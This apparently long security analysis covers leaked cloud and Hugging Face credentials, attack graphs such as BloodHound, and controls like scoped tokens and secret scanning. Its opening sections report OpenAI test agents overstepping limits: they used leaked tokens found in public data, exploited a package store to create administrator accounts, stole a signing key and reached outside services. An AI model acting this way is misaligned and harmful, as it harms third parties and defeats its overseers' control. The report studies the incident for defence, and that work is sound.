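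Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, also traces the entry to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the processing software, and does not mention leaked user tokens. The company's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, likewise describes two routes of initial access.

Hugging Face has since corrected the timeline. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it revised the stated length of the campaign and the description of the datasets, and on July 30 it corrected its account of third parties' role in the events. None of the corrections Dubach lists concerns the exposed tokens.

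The 14 tokens made the intrusion easier and put other people's names on some of the uploads, but nobody has shown that the intrusion depended on them. Anyone can open a free Hugging Face account and upload a dataset, so revoking the tokens would not have stopped another attacker from exploiting the flaws. Without the tokens, the agents would have had to register an account or find another token. OpenAI does not say whether they tried to register.

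There is also no evidence that the agents used the tokens to alter popular models, the danger Lasso had warned about. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or applications.

### Other services

eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts at four services other than Hugging Face. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, the agents stored data in one account, used another to hold attack files and pass on requests, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI found no evidence that the providers or their other customers had been compromised.

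At 18:14 UTC on July 9, agents found credentials for an account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 in a public archive of pastebin posts (short texts shared online). The first upload to the account came 45 minutes later, and agents kept using it until July 13. By comparison, the xAI key that GitGuardian reported in 2025 still worked 59 days after the first warning.

### Token use without a person choosing the target

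People have used software to search for leaked tokens for years. Lasso, Wiz and GitGuardian have all done so, and thieves can too. In those searches, a person chose the service, wrote the search and decided what to do with the results. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to look for Hugging Face tokens. The agents chose the site because it might have held a file or an answer they needed, then found the tokens, checked them and used them.

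Leaving a token in public is risky even for a student with no valuable models, who might reasonably assume that no thief would bother with her account. The agents needed permission to write to Hugging Face, so they had little reason to care what the accounts contained, and an empty one would have served just as well.

The incident does not show how often AI agents do this. For the July tests, OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers get. The agents in the intrusion mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. However, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also checked exposed Hugging Face credentials and created a repository.

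In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI stands to benefit from that result, and the experiments measured break-ins during a hacking test. They did not test what an agent would do with a leaked token it found during ordinary work. The May 13 token use began with a missing protein file, in a task apparently unrelated to security.

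### The credential that OpenAI's workloads shared

OpenAI also had a credential problem, because many of its research workloads used the same credential to log in to an internal package store. These workloads are the training runs and tests in which agents operate, and they often need to install software. The store, which ran on JFrog's Artifactory software, supplied copies of software packages so that the workloads did not have to connect directly to the internet.

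Sharing one credential saves the work of issuing and tracking a separate one for each run, but every workload then accesses the store as the same principal. If 500 agents share a credential and one of them saves a suspicious file, the log shows only that one of the 500 did it. With a separate credential for each run, the same log entry would identify the run.

Investigators can still use other evidence, such as network addresses and request times. On June 27, after an alert about suspicious network activity, OpenAI's responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, even though many workloads shared the credential. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, so a clearer log might not have changed the outcome here.

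Revoking the credential has the same drawback as replacing an Azure account key. If OpenAI had revoked it to cut off one agent, every other workload that used it would also have lost access. This disruption discourages quick revocation.

OpenAI provided the shared credential so that agents could obtain packages, but it also let them save their own files to the store without exploiting any flaw. On June 26, agents used the credential and a flaw in the store's software to obtain administrator rights, then created administrator accounts. Revoking the shared credential afterward would not have removed those accounts.

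OpenAI discovered the compromise on July 5, after heavy use by the agents had made the store unavailable. It took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, over July 5 and 6, removed the shared credential from new workloads. The security tests resumed on July 7, and the next day the agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store, using different flaws. Removing the shared credential was sensible, but it did not prevent the later Hugging Face intrusion.

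The rebuilt store also had a token problem. On July 9, it issued agents anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, 8,760 times the one-hour maximum in NIST and CISA guidance. Anonymous tokens identify their holders even less than shared credentials do. The agents later tried to turn this access into administrator rights, but OpenAI says they failed.

Four days later, agents stole the key the store used to sign its tokens. Like an Azure account key, it let anyone who had it sign new tokens. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and signed themselves a new administrator token. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

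### Matching credentials

By July 16, Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had taken, and had begun replacing others as a precaution. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. It did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

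On July 20, while investigating an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in the account at Organization 1. It asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two in its response to the July intrusion, and the companies realized they might be investigating the same event. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account.

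*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarizes the reply as saying that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. OpenAI's report confirms this for only two credentials and does not say how many there were, so some of the others may still have worked a week after the intrusion ended.

Matching credentials are good evidence of a common intruder only if few people could have had them. Several strangers could have independently copied the 14 user tokens from the public dataset. A match between secrets taken from inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI does not say which kind the two matching credentials were, but Hugging Face had replaced them while cleaning up its own systems, which suggests they were internal secrets.

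It is less clear what happened to the 14 user tokens. Hugging Face disclosed that it revoked the "affected credentials and tokens" but did not say whether these were among them. OpenAI's report does not mention whether anyone warned the tokens' owners or removed the tokens from the dataset where the agent found them.

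## Why attack graphs built from identities miss these tokens

Security teams use attack graphs to look for routes an intruder could take to their most important systems. Graphs built from identities start from named accounts, so they would not have shown Microsoft's storage link, which worked for people without an account.

### How the graph works

BloodHound, made by the security company SpecterOps, is a widely used tool for drawing these graphs. The first version, released in 2016, covered only Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of the users and computers on a company network, according to SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025). BloodHound now also covers Entra and Azure, and its companion program AzureHound collects the Azure data.

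The nodes are users, groups, applications, computers and other resources. An edge from A to B generally means that someone who controls A can act as B or take control of it, so edges point in the direction of an attack. In an example from BloodHound's older documentation, an edge runs from a user to the administrators' group they belong to, because the user has all the group's privileges.

SpecterOps contrasts this with an access graph, which auditors use to check who has permission for what. Suppose Alice administers a workstation where Bob is logged in. An access graph links Alice to the workstation but shows no connection between her and Bob. But an administrator can copy Bob's credentials from the workstation's memory, so an attack graph has one edge from Alice to the workstation and another from the workstation to Bob. An intruder who takes over Alice's account can then do everything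 Bob can do.

To find out what an intruder can reach, the software searches outward from a starting node:

```
reached = {starting node}
repeat
    for every edge A → B:
        if A is in reached, add B to reached
until a full pass adds nothing new
```

A path to the target exists if the final set contains the target. SpecterOps describes an ordinary user three steps from Domain Admin, the group that controls a whole Windows network. The route goes through a group whose membership the user can change, a computer where someone else has logged in, and a badly set permission. Fixing any of the three breaks that route.

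If the search finds no path, that proves only that the edges in the graph don't form one. In July 2024, Microsoft disclosed that ESXi, VMware's software for running virtual machines, gave full control to any group named "ESX Admins" in a company's directory, no matter who had created it. SpecterOps found real networks in which very broad groups of users had a route to that group. A graph with no rule for the group's name would have shown no path from those users to the ESXi servers.

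### A worked example

In labmodels, the invented storage account from the SAS example, the researcher has a role that lets her read and write files. An outsider has no role and no account in the team's directory. The researcher publishes an account SAS in a public repository, and an administrator later removes her role.

```
1. Role          researcher → labmodels
2. Repository    outsider → public repository
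                 researcher → public repository
3. Token         public repository → token
                 token → labmodels
4. Role removed  delete researcher → labmodels
```

Running the search after each step gives these results:

| Step | Outsider can reach | Researcher can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Role | Nothing | labmodels |
| 2. Repository | Repository | Repository, labmodels |
| 3. Token | Repository, token, labmodels | Repository, token, labmodels |
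| 4. Role removed | Repository, token, labmodels | Repository, token, labmodels |

After her role is removed, the researcher can still open the files with her own public link, as can anyone else, although the account's access page no longer lists her. A graph made only of principals and role assignments would contain one edge after step 1 and none after step 4, so the account would look safest when the public link was the only remaining way to reach the files.

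The full graph also shows which edge to remove. Deleting the token from the repository removes one edge, but every copy in another repository adds a new edge to the same token. All these routes end with the edge from the token to labmodels, so replacing the account key closes them all by removing that edge.

With a user delegation SAS, step 4 would also have closed the outsider's route, because that type of token works only while its creator has the necessary role. The simple search above cannot represent this condition, because it counts a node as reachable if any single edge leads to it. The software would have to check the token and the role together and draw the edge only if both were valid. BloodHound already handles some combinations this way, such as the DCSync edge documented by SpecterOps, which represents an attack that requires two separate permissions on a Windows network.

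The example also treats all edges the same. A real token might grant only read access, which is enough to steal a model but not to replace it, so a useful edge would need to record the token's permissions and expiry date.

### BloodHound's coverage of Azure storage

BloodHound's standard graph can't reproduce even step 1 because it has no node for a storage account. SpecterOps' documentation lists 20 specific types of Azure object, including virtual machines, web apps, container registries and key vaults (stores for passwords and encryption keys), but not storage accounts or blob containers. None of the documented Azure edges is specific to storage.

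Apparently, AzureHound collects the names of storage accounts but BloodHound leaves them out of its attack graph. SpecterOps' *Keeping a Short Leash* lists the 17 requests that AzureHound sends to Azure's management service, two of which fetch the organization's storage accounts and the containers in them. But SpecterOps' *AzureHound Data Collection and Permissions* does not include storage in its list of the Azure information used to find attack paths.

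SpecterOps has expanded the Azure coverage several times. On April 13, 2023, ten weeks before Wiz reported Microsoft's link, SpecterOps (2023) announced seven new types of Azure object, none of them for storage. The company's release summaries up to November 19, 2026 list no storage type added since.

SpecterOps does not explain the choice, but it describes an attack graph as showing how control of one identity leads to control of another, which suggests a reason. A virtual machine or web app can have its own identity, which an intruder can take over, while a storage account mostly holds files. Leaving out files may be reasonable for a company worried about someone taking over its network, but an AI company's files may be the most valuable thing it has.

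Some storage access does show up indirectly. If a user has the Contributor role on a resource group, a folder-like collection of Azure resources, BloodHound draws an edge from the user to the group. A defender who knows that the group contains labmodels can work out that the user controls labmodels. SpecterOps' *AZContributor* warns that AzureHound does not collect some exceptions to the role.

According to SpecterOps' *AZGetKeys*, the AZGetKeys edge shows who can read keys from a key vault. The name is misleading because it might suggest that the edge shows who can read storage account keys.

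Users can fill some of these gaps with OpenGraph, a BloodHound feature for adding new kinds of node and edge. A team could use it to add its storage accounts and everyone with a role on them. This would complete step 1 of the example but not step 3, because the team would have to know about the token before adding it to the graph.

### Why the tokens are missing

AzureHound collects users and roles by querying Azure, but Azure keeps no list of account SAS tokens, so they are missing from the graph. An account SAS also doesn't identify a principal, so even someone who finds one can't tell from it which user's node to attach it to.

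Account SAS tokens fit poorly in graphs that include credentials but define them by their owners. SlashID's *Azure* describes another company's identity graph, with nodes for both storage accounts and credentials. It defines a credential as something "tied to an identity", such as a password or token. The edge for an account SAS would have to connect the token to the storage account without passing through any identity.

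A Hugging Face token or Weights & Biases key has an owner, but the owner's account is in another company's directory. An employer's Entra directory lists the employee and her groups, but normally not her Hugging Face username, the tokens she has created, or the other Hugging Face organizations she belongs to.

Software could connect the two directories. Since March 2026, BloodHound has been able to link nodes from different systems by a shared property, such as an email address or username. SpecterOps supplies collectors for GitHub, the sign-in service Okta, and Jamf, which manages Apple computers. Its release summaries list none for Hugging Face or Weights & Biases. A company could write its own collector, since administrators on both services can see information about their members' tokens or keys. Matching by email would work for an employee who registered with her work address, but could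 miss one who had used the same personal account since university.

Even a complete list of tokens would not show who can get copies of them. The xAI key was in an employee's public repository, one Hugging Face token was in a deleted fork, and the 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents used were in a public dataset. A collector reads only the systems it is connected to, and no company can connect one to every place where a stranger might have pasted a token.

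A typical search also begins at an account or computer inside the organization, because SpecterOps wants organizations to work out what could happen "when (not if)" an attacker gains access. That is a sensible way to plan for a stolen password, but it will miss the route of someone who downloads files through a public link without taking over any account.

Microsoft's catalogue of attacks on storage lists eight ways to get initial access to a storage account, and only one is through an authorized principal's account. The others include valid SAS tokens, valid account keys, anonymous public access, file-transfer credentials, and object replication, which copies files between accounts. An identity graph is designed mainly to cover access through principals. The catalogue doesn't give the frequency of each method, so the share of attacks that such a graph would reveal could be higher or lower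 than one in eight.

### Who can read the account key

An identity graph can still help with account SAS tokens by showing who can fetch the account key and so create them. Fetching the key requires permission for the "listkeys" action, according to Microsoft's *AZT605.1*. The broad Owner and Contributor roles include this permission, as do some storage management roles.

If labmodels had a node, a team could draw an edge to it from every principal with this permission. In a large organization there might be surprisingly many edges, since people often receive the Contributor role for reasons unrelated to storage. Each of these principals could create a token that gives a stranger access to every file in the account. Removing the permission from people who don't need it would reduce the number who could create tokens, but it would not affect existing tokens.

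BloodHound's documentation describes no edge for this permission. An analyst can find many of the people who have it by looking for Owner and Contributor roles on resource groups and the subscriptions that contain them, but the narrower storage roles have no edges of their own.

Other products cover this better. Veza's *Notes & Supported Entities* describes an access graph that includes blob containers and records whether each storage account accepts requests signed with its key. According to Microsoft, an account with this setting turned off requires Entra authorization for every request, including those made with an SAS. Turning it off would therefore have disabled the token in Microsoft's repository.

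If an account's setting is left blank, Veza's documentation treats it as off, while Microsoft's treats it as on. If Veza's software works as documented, a security team could conclude that an account rejects account SAS tokens when it accepts them. Microsoft's version is safer to follow because Microsoft runs the service. Blank is the default, so the mistake could affect many accounts.

A graph of current permissions leaves out anyone who saved the key earlier and has since lost her role.

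Logs can supply part of this history, because Azure records when someone retrieves an account's keys. Elastic's *Azure Storage Account Keys Accessed by Privileged User* describes an alert that fires when a user with a powerful role retrieves storage keys for the first time in seven days. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, says the group Storm-0501 retrieved keys this way in ransomware campaigns. The group had first taken over accounts with powerful roles, so an identity graph could have shown that part of the route.

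The same record might help trace a leaked account SAS, since creating one in Azure's web portal involves fetching the key. An investigator could compare the token's start time with recent key retrievals. This could suggest who created the token but not prove it, because people and programs also fetch keys for other reasons, and someone who saved the key months earlier would not need to fetch it again.

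### Permission lists and capabilities

Computer scientists have studied the difference between a role and a bearer token since the 1960s. One way to describe permissions is an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. For the researcher's team, it might look like this:

| | Model files | Workstation backups |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Read, write | Read, write |
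| Colleague | Read | None |
| Outsider | None | None |

A system can store this table by column, so that each resource has a list of who may use it. This is called an access control list, and Azure's role assignments work in much the same way. A system can also store the table by row, so that each user or program holds its own permissions, called capabilities. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) traces the term to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, and defines a capability as the name of an object paired with a set of access rights. An SAS link has both parts, because its address names the storage and its token lists the permissions. The token's signature prevents anyone from changing those permissions.

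Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argued in *Capability Myths Demolished* that access control lists and capabilities are not equivalent, because the table of permissions that both contain does not show how those permissions can change. Many people had concluded from the table that they were equivalent. An access control list refers to people by name, so somebody must register each person before giving her access. A capability does not require a list of names, which is much of the reason Microsoft's researchers would have found a link convenient.

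Miller and colleagues also argued that people used the word "capability" for quite different designs. In one, which they call capabilities as keys, a capability is like a door key that its holder can copy and give to anyone. In another, the object-capability system, one program can pass a capability to a second program only if the first already has a capability to communicate with the second. They wrote that all the major capability systems used the object-capability design.

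This restriction makes a graph search reliable. If two groups of programs have no direct or indirect connection, no program in one group can send a capability to the other, so the groups stay separate however their members behave. An administrator can confirm that they are separate by searching the graph of existing connections.

An attack graph depends on the same reasoning. The absence of a path rules out access only if the graph includes every way access can spread. An SAS token breaks this condition because it is ordinary text that the researcher can paste into an email, a chat or a public script. Azure does not check whether she was allowed to communicate with whoever reads it, so the token can connect two parts of the graph that had no path between them.

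The computer scientist Li Gong raised this objection to capabilities in 1989, writing that a capability is generally a string of bits that "can propagate in many ways without detection". Miller and colleagues replied that this was wrong about most capability systems, which keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, but they accepted that in some systems a capability is just a string. Gong's description fits an SAS token well because it is also just a string.

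The closest comparison in the paper is SPKI, an internet standard for signed certificates. Each certificate names a resource and a kind of access, and its holder can give a copy to anyone. Miller and colleagues concluded that owners cannot stop access from spreading in SPKI. In the general model of capabilities as keys, owners cannot revoke access either. That model also assumes that nobody can steal a key from its holder, which doesn't hold for a token published by mistake.

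Object-capability systems can revoke access by adding an intermediary. If Alice wants to let Bob use a file for a while, she gives him a capability to a small forwarding program rather than to the file. Bob's requests pass through the program until Alice tells it to stop, at which point Bob loses access, as does anyone he has passed his capability to. David Redell described this method in 1974.

Deleting a stored access policy disables every copy of an SAS linked to it, and deleting a Hugging Face token disables every copy of that token. Both are still strings that anyone can copy, so the owner can revoke access but cannot control who receives it.

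Jerry Leichter, quoted by Frantz (2015) in a mailing-list thread titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, wrote that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering complaints about capabilities with extensions to the original model. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, instead blamed the earlier analysis, which they said had looked only at the arrangement of the access graph and so had "proved" that capability systems could not enforce policies such as revocation. In the example with Alice and Bob, the graph shows a route through the forwarding program, but whether the route works depends on what the program does. Leichter's criticism has little bearing on SAS tokens, because both sides would agree that copyable strings are hard to contain.

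### Graphs that include leaked credentials

Attack graphs can include leaked tokens once someone has found them and worked out what they give access to. BloodHound's GitHub extension, which SpecterOps announced in March 2026, does this for one type of token by making each of GitHub's secret-scanning alerts a node. SpecterOps documents an edge from an alert to a user, which means that whoever has the leaked token can act as that user.

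The software draws this edge only if the alert is still open, the secret is a GitHub personal access token, and GitHub confirms that the token works. The last check avoids false paths through expired tokens, much as Lasso tested Hugging Face tokens before counting them.

If GitHub flagged an SAS token or a Hugging Face token in the same repository, the alert could appear as a node, since SpecterOps says alerts cover any known secret pattern. But this edge would not connect the alert to anything, because GitHub did not issue the token. The graph would show that a secret had leaked, but not which files it gave access to. Microsoft's link might not have had a node at all, because GitHub's check probably did not flag it at the time.

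SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes an attack that an identity graph could help explain. In an intrusion that Google reported, attackers with access to a GitHub account took a second access token from a secret stored on GitHub. The token belonged to an account for automated programs. The attackers used that account to take over an Amazon cloud role that trusted programs running on GitHub, and through it reached the victim's production systems. Every step led from one known identity to another, so an identity graph suits this attack much better than it suits a storage link.

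Adding other kinds of secret is harder. Crandell (2025) described the problem in *Taming the Attack Graph* after a simulated attack on a SpecterOps client. The attackers had obtained a GitHub token with administrator rights and used it to read all the organization's secret-scanning alerts, which contained the secrets in full. They then tried the leaked Google Cloud credentials one by one until they found one with the access they needed.

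When Crandell tried to draw the attack as a graph, the secret scanner did not fit because it held credentials for many unrelated systems. Most nodes lead to one target or a handful, but the scanner's node might have needed edges to hundreds. Crandell split the scanner into separate alerts, each with an edge to the identity whose credential it contained. He also released SecretHound, a BloodHound extension for modeling secrets.

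Linking each alert to one identity works for a Google service account or a Windows user. It would also work for a Hugging Face token if the graph contained Hugging Face accounts. An account SAS instead needs an edge from the alert to the storage account.

Crandell pointed out that credentials also collect in password managers, shared folders, wikis and the systems that build software. BloodHound extensions exist for several of these, including 1Password and network file shares. They could reveal routes that a directory alone does not, such as an employee reading an administrator's password in a configuration file. But they all start from places the organization knows about.

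Another approach is to collect the credentials that a cloud service records. Bishop Fox's *Additional Nodes* describes an Azure graph with nodes for the secrets and certificates that applications use to sign in. Entra stores a record of each one with its application, so a collector can find it without searching code. This is useful for tracking old application passwords, but Azure keeps no such record of account SAS tokens.

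### From storage back to an identity

An attack graph that leaves out storage can also miss a route that ends at an identity. The cloud security company Orca Security found one involving Azure Functions, a service that runs small programs in response to events. Azure keeps their code in storage accounts. A program may also have a managed identity, an account that Azure creates so the program can use other services without a password.

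Orca's attack started with full access to an organization's storage accounts. An attacker could find the accounts that held program code and change that code. When Azure ran the altered program, the attacker's code could copy the managed identity's access token and send it to the attacker. With that token, the attacker could use whatever the program was allowed to use, and in some cases run commands on virtual machines.

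Ganapathi (2023) reported in *New toxic combination of default and common configurations in Azure* that Microsoft's security response team had acknowledged this as an important problem. Ganapathi's company, JupiterOne, sells a tool for investigating such configurations and was a partner of Orca.

Part of this route is already in BloodHound. It has nodes for function apps, and an edge from an Azure resource to its managed identity. The missing edge is the one from the storage account to the program whose code it holds. Combined with the worked example, the complete route would be:

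```
outsider → public repository → token → storage account
         → function app → managed identity → other resources
```

Orca's attack began with full access, which many leaked tokens don't grant. An account SAS that could overwrite the code files would probably be enough, but a read-only token would not. A graph that began at the function app would show how much damage the managed identity could do, but not that a stranger with a SAS link could reach the app.

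Azure Machine Learning may carry a similar risk, because a workspace's default storage can hold copies of the team's code. If an intruder altered that code and a later training job ran it, the altered code would run with the job's permissions. The name of Microsoft's exposed account suggests it was a workspace's default storage, and the leaked token let anyone who held it overwrite files there. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft has reported whether any job still ran code from that account.

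## Which controls would have changed each case

The link in Microsoft's repository let strangers read private workstation backups and overwrite public models. A read-only token would have protected the models, and keeping the models in their own storage account would have protected the backups, but either control alone would have left the other files exposed.

### Separate storage, permissions and scope

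Wiz recommended using dedicated storage accounts to share files with outsiders. An account SAS works only in the account whose key signed it. If Microsoft's researchers had copied the models to a separate account, a token with the same full control and 2051 expiry would have exposed only the models, though visitors could still have replaced a model with a malicious file.

| Token and storage | Could strangers read the private files? | Could strangers overwrite the models? |
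|---|---|---|
| Full control, shared account (what happened) | Yes | Yes |
| Full control, separate account | No | Yes |
| Read-only, shared account | Yes | No |
| Read-only, separate account | No | No |

With a separate account for public files, a research team has to copy some files at each release. The protection fails if a private file later ends up in that account, which can happen without anyone deciding to put it there. If the exposed account was a workspace's default storage, as its name suggests, training jobs would have kept adding logs and code to it. The public account therefore has to be one that no job writes to.

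A download link can be read-only without any loss, because visitors have no reason to change the files. Read-only permission would also have kept strangers from altering Llama, Pythia and Bloom with the Hugging Face tokens that Lasso found in 2023, although a read token still gave access to its owner's private models. Weights & Biases users cannot make this choice, since the company's documentation describes no read-only key. The 14 Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found in July 2026 could not have been used to upload files if they had been read-only.

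A service SAS limited to the models' container would have protected Microsoft's backups without a second account. Azure now also allows a scope narrower than a container, since a user delegation SAS can be limited to files whose names begin with a chosen prefix. Fine-grained Hugging Face tokens offer similar limits for repositories. All of these require a researcher to know in advance which files a job will need, and the job may fail halfway through if its token is too narrow. Narrow scope would have done less against OpenAI's agents, because they needed only somewhere to put a file.

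Public files can also be shared without a token. An Azure owner can allow anonymous read access to a container, which lets visitors download its files from an ordinary address but not change them. Microsoft's *Configure access control for storage accounts* advises owners to leave this off unless they have a specific need for public files. It has been off by default in new storage accounts since a change announced in *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (Chakraborti, 2023). An administrator has to turn anonymous access on deliberately and can see afterwards that it is on, so it is safer than any SAS for a permanent public download, provided the container holds nothing private. However, the default may lead a researcher who is not allowed to change it to create a hidden SAS link instead.

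### Expiry

An expiry date suits a private exchange of files better than a public download. The first token in Microsoft's repository did expire, and the next day somebody replaced it with one that would last 30 years. If the replacement had lasted only as long as the first token, it would have expired in December 2022, six months before Wiz found it. The team would probably have renewed it again to keep the download working. At each renewal, the team could have checked what the token gave access to, but nothing in Azure required this.

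Expiry helps more when people publish tokens by accident, because nobody needs the published copy to keep working. OpenAI's agents found credentials in a public dataset and an archive of pastebin posts, where the credentials had probably been for much longer than an hour. The agents began using one 45 minutes after finding it, too soon for most owners to react, but a one-hour token would almost certainly have expired before the agents found it. Hugging Face's documentation describes no such expiry option for ordinary user tokens.

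Azure's optional SAS expiration policy would have stopped the 30-year token only if the owner had set it to block long-lived tokens, because by default it just logs them. Blocking also stops tokens that have no start time, since Azure cannot calculate how long they last, so turning it on may break programs that use short-lived tokens without that optional field.

Some owners have to replace both account keys before they can set a policy, because Azure has no creation date for the existing keys. If that was true of Microsoft's exposed account, replacing the keys would have disabled the leaked token before the policy took effect. Microsoft also notes that blocking does not work for a service SAS linked to a stored access policy. A team can use this exception to keep a permanent, read-only download link while blocking long-lived account SAS tokens, but a colleague who finds the limit inconvenient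 can also use it to avoid the limit.

Microsoft plans to remove access tokens from the addresses that programs can use to fetch SharePoint and OneDrive files, even though each token is short-lived and works for a single item. According to Microsoft's *Pre-authenticated (tempauth) URLs are retiring* (2026), the affected services will stop issuing these addresses from April 1, 2027, because systems log, cache and forward addresses. Programs will instead have to send a Microsoft Entra token in a separate part of the request. A thief could still use a stolen Entra token, but fewer systems would have kept a copy. The change does not apply to SAS links for Azure storage.

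### Turning off account keys

The owner of an Azure storage account can make it refuse every request that depends on its account keys. This would have disabled both tokens in the PC Manager links and the one in the AI repository. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* explains that user delegation SAS and anonymous reading continue to work.

Owners may leave the keys on, the default, because turning them off would immediately break any program that still uses them. Azure Cloud Shell, a command line that runs in the browser, would lose access to the files it keeps in the account. By default, Azure's web portal also uses the account key to open shared network drives, and Azure Machine Learning workspaces use it for their storage. Microsoft recommends logging requests to find which programs depend on the keys, then moving those programs to Entra before turning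 the keys off.

User delegation SAS, an alternative to the keys, used to cover only ordinary files and data-lake storage, but Microsoft has extended it to tables, shared drives and message queues. However, turning off the keys also disables service SAS with a stored access policy, which can provide a permanent download link. Without it, the team would have to allow anonymous reading or publish its models elsewhere.

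Anyone with permission to change the storage account can turn the keys back on. The built-in roles that include this permission also let their holders fetch the keys, so one person could do both. An organization can block the change with Azure Policy, a service that applies rules to many accounts at once. Wiz suggested another method: removing everyone's permission to fetch the keys, then replacing the keys. Nobody can then create new account SAS tokens, and the old ones stop working. This works only if the owner does both, because someone with a saved copy of the old key could otherwise still sign valid tokens.

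### Tokens tied to a named user

With a user-bound user delegation SAS, a stranger who copies the link cannot use it. The creator writes the recipient's Entra ID and the ID of the recipient's organization into the token before signing it. The token is no longer a bearer token, because the recipient must also sign in to Entra so that Azure can check the sign-in against those IDs.

ellievail announced the feature as a public preview on February 26, 2026, in all of Azure's public regions and at no extra charge. Microsoft does not appear to have announced general availability since then, although Microsoft already recommends the feature in its programming documentation as a way to prevent unintended use.

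The researcher in the labmodels example could use it to share an unreleased checkpoint with a partner at a university. The partner would look up two IDs and send them to her. Her organization would have to allow sharing across organizations on that storage account, and she would need the roles that let her create the token. She would also have to send a new token at least every seven days. If the partner pasted the link into a public script, readers of the script could not open the checkpoint. The partner could still download the checkpoint and pass it on, and anyone who took over the partner's Entra account could also use the link.

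User-bound tokens do not suit public downloads. The readers of a public GitHub repository are anonymous, so the researcher does not know whose IDs to write into the token, and many readers have no Entra account. A user-bound token would have prevented the Microsoft leak, but it would also have made the link useless to its intended readers. Such tokens would help most with private sharing that might otherwise rely on a long-lived link, but none of the documented leaks clearly began that way.

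### Credentials issued to a job

A training script with a stored key can leak that key whenever someone publishes the script. To avoid this, the job can obtain a temporary credential each time it runs:

1. The system running the job gives it a signed statement of its identity, such as the name of the project and the code repository.
2. The job sends the statement to the service that holds the files.
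3. The service checks the signature and looks for a rule that lets this job have access.
4. The service issues a credential that expires soon afterward.

The script contains no secret, so publishing it does not expose one. Hugging Face and Weights & Biases already support this method for some automated jobs. On Azure, the closest equivalent is a managed identity, which Microsoft lists as the first choice for any program that runs there, with account keys as the last resort.

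Checking an identity takes time, which matters when a job reads millions of small files. In November 2026, Azure began a preview of a faster method, described in Microsoft's *Faster, Secure Reads for AI Workloads*. The job signs in through Entra once and requests a session covering one container. Azure checks the job's permissions and returns a session token and a session key. For the next five minutes, the job sends each request with the token and a signature it calculates using the key.

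A thief who copied one of these requests from a log would have the session token but not the key needed to sign another request. Azure also ties the session to the network context of the client that opened it. Because Azure checks permissions only at the start of a session, a job may be able to keep reading after an administrator removes its role, until the five-minute session ends. In the preview, sessions work only for reading files. Writing, deleting and listing still require an Entra token.

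Job credentials would not have affected Microsoft's public link. They would have helped more with the experiment-tracker keys that Wiz found in shell scripts and configuration files. If OpenAI had given each research run its own job credential instead of having its workloads share one, it could have cut off one run at a time. But the agents that attacked the package store also exploited flaws in its software, which job credentials would not have fixed.

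Setting up the identity and its access rules takes more work than pasting in a key, and the method does not help with scripts on a researcher's own laptop. It also fails if an intruder can run code inside the job, because that code can request credentials just as the job does, as in Orca's attack on Azure Functions. Each credential expires, but the code can request another for as long as the job runs.

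### How secret scanning works

A secret scanner first searches text for patterns. Simplified versions for three of the credentials in these cases might be:

```
hf_ followed by 30 or more letters or digits     Hugging Face token
40 letters and digits                            older Weights & Biases key
sp=...  se=...  sig=...  in one address           Azure SAS
```

The pattern for Hugging Face tokens rarely matches anything else, while the pattern for Weights & Biases keys needs a nearby word such as "wandb", the name of the tracker's software. An SAS link is unusual because it contains its own permissions and expiry date, so a scanner can flag a 30-year token with write permission without contacting Azure. The scanner cannot determine which files the token opens.

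The scanner may then test the credential with the service that issued it, as Lasso did, but this isn't possible for every secret. A password or private key often doesn't show which computer it belongs to. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that 46% of the leaked secrets it rated critical had no automatic test, so a team that dealt only with confirmed secrets would have ignored them.

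When the scanner finds a match, it can block the upload, warn the owner or have the credential revoked. Blocking is the most effective because the secret never becomes public, but GitHub reserves it for formats it can recognize with confidence. Revocation depends on the issuer. GitHub and Hugging Face can revoke their own leaked tokens, but someone who finds a Weights & Biases key can only report it.

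Automatically revoking an account SAS would be hard for Microsoft to justify, because Microsoft would have to replace the customer's account key, which might stop many unrelated programs. Scanners can find these tokens, but somebody who knows the storage account has to act on the warning.

Better pattern matching would have changed little in the Microsoft and xAI cases, where scanners found the credential but the first alert did not lead anyone to revoke it.

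Scanning could have helped more with the 14 Hugging Face tokens in the public dataset, because Hugging Face hosted the dataset and could also revoke the tokens. *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, scanned 7.6 petabytes of public training data on Hugging Face and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

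### How long leaked secrets keep working

GitGuardian made the largest recent measurement of what happens to secrets after they leak. It retested secrets that had worked when it found them in public code in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of the secrets that worked in the first retest had stopped working by the second.

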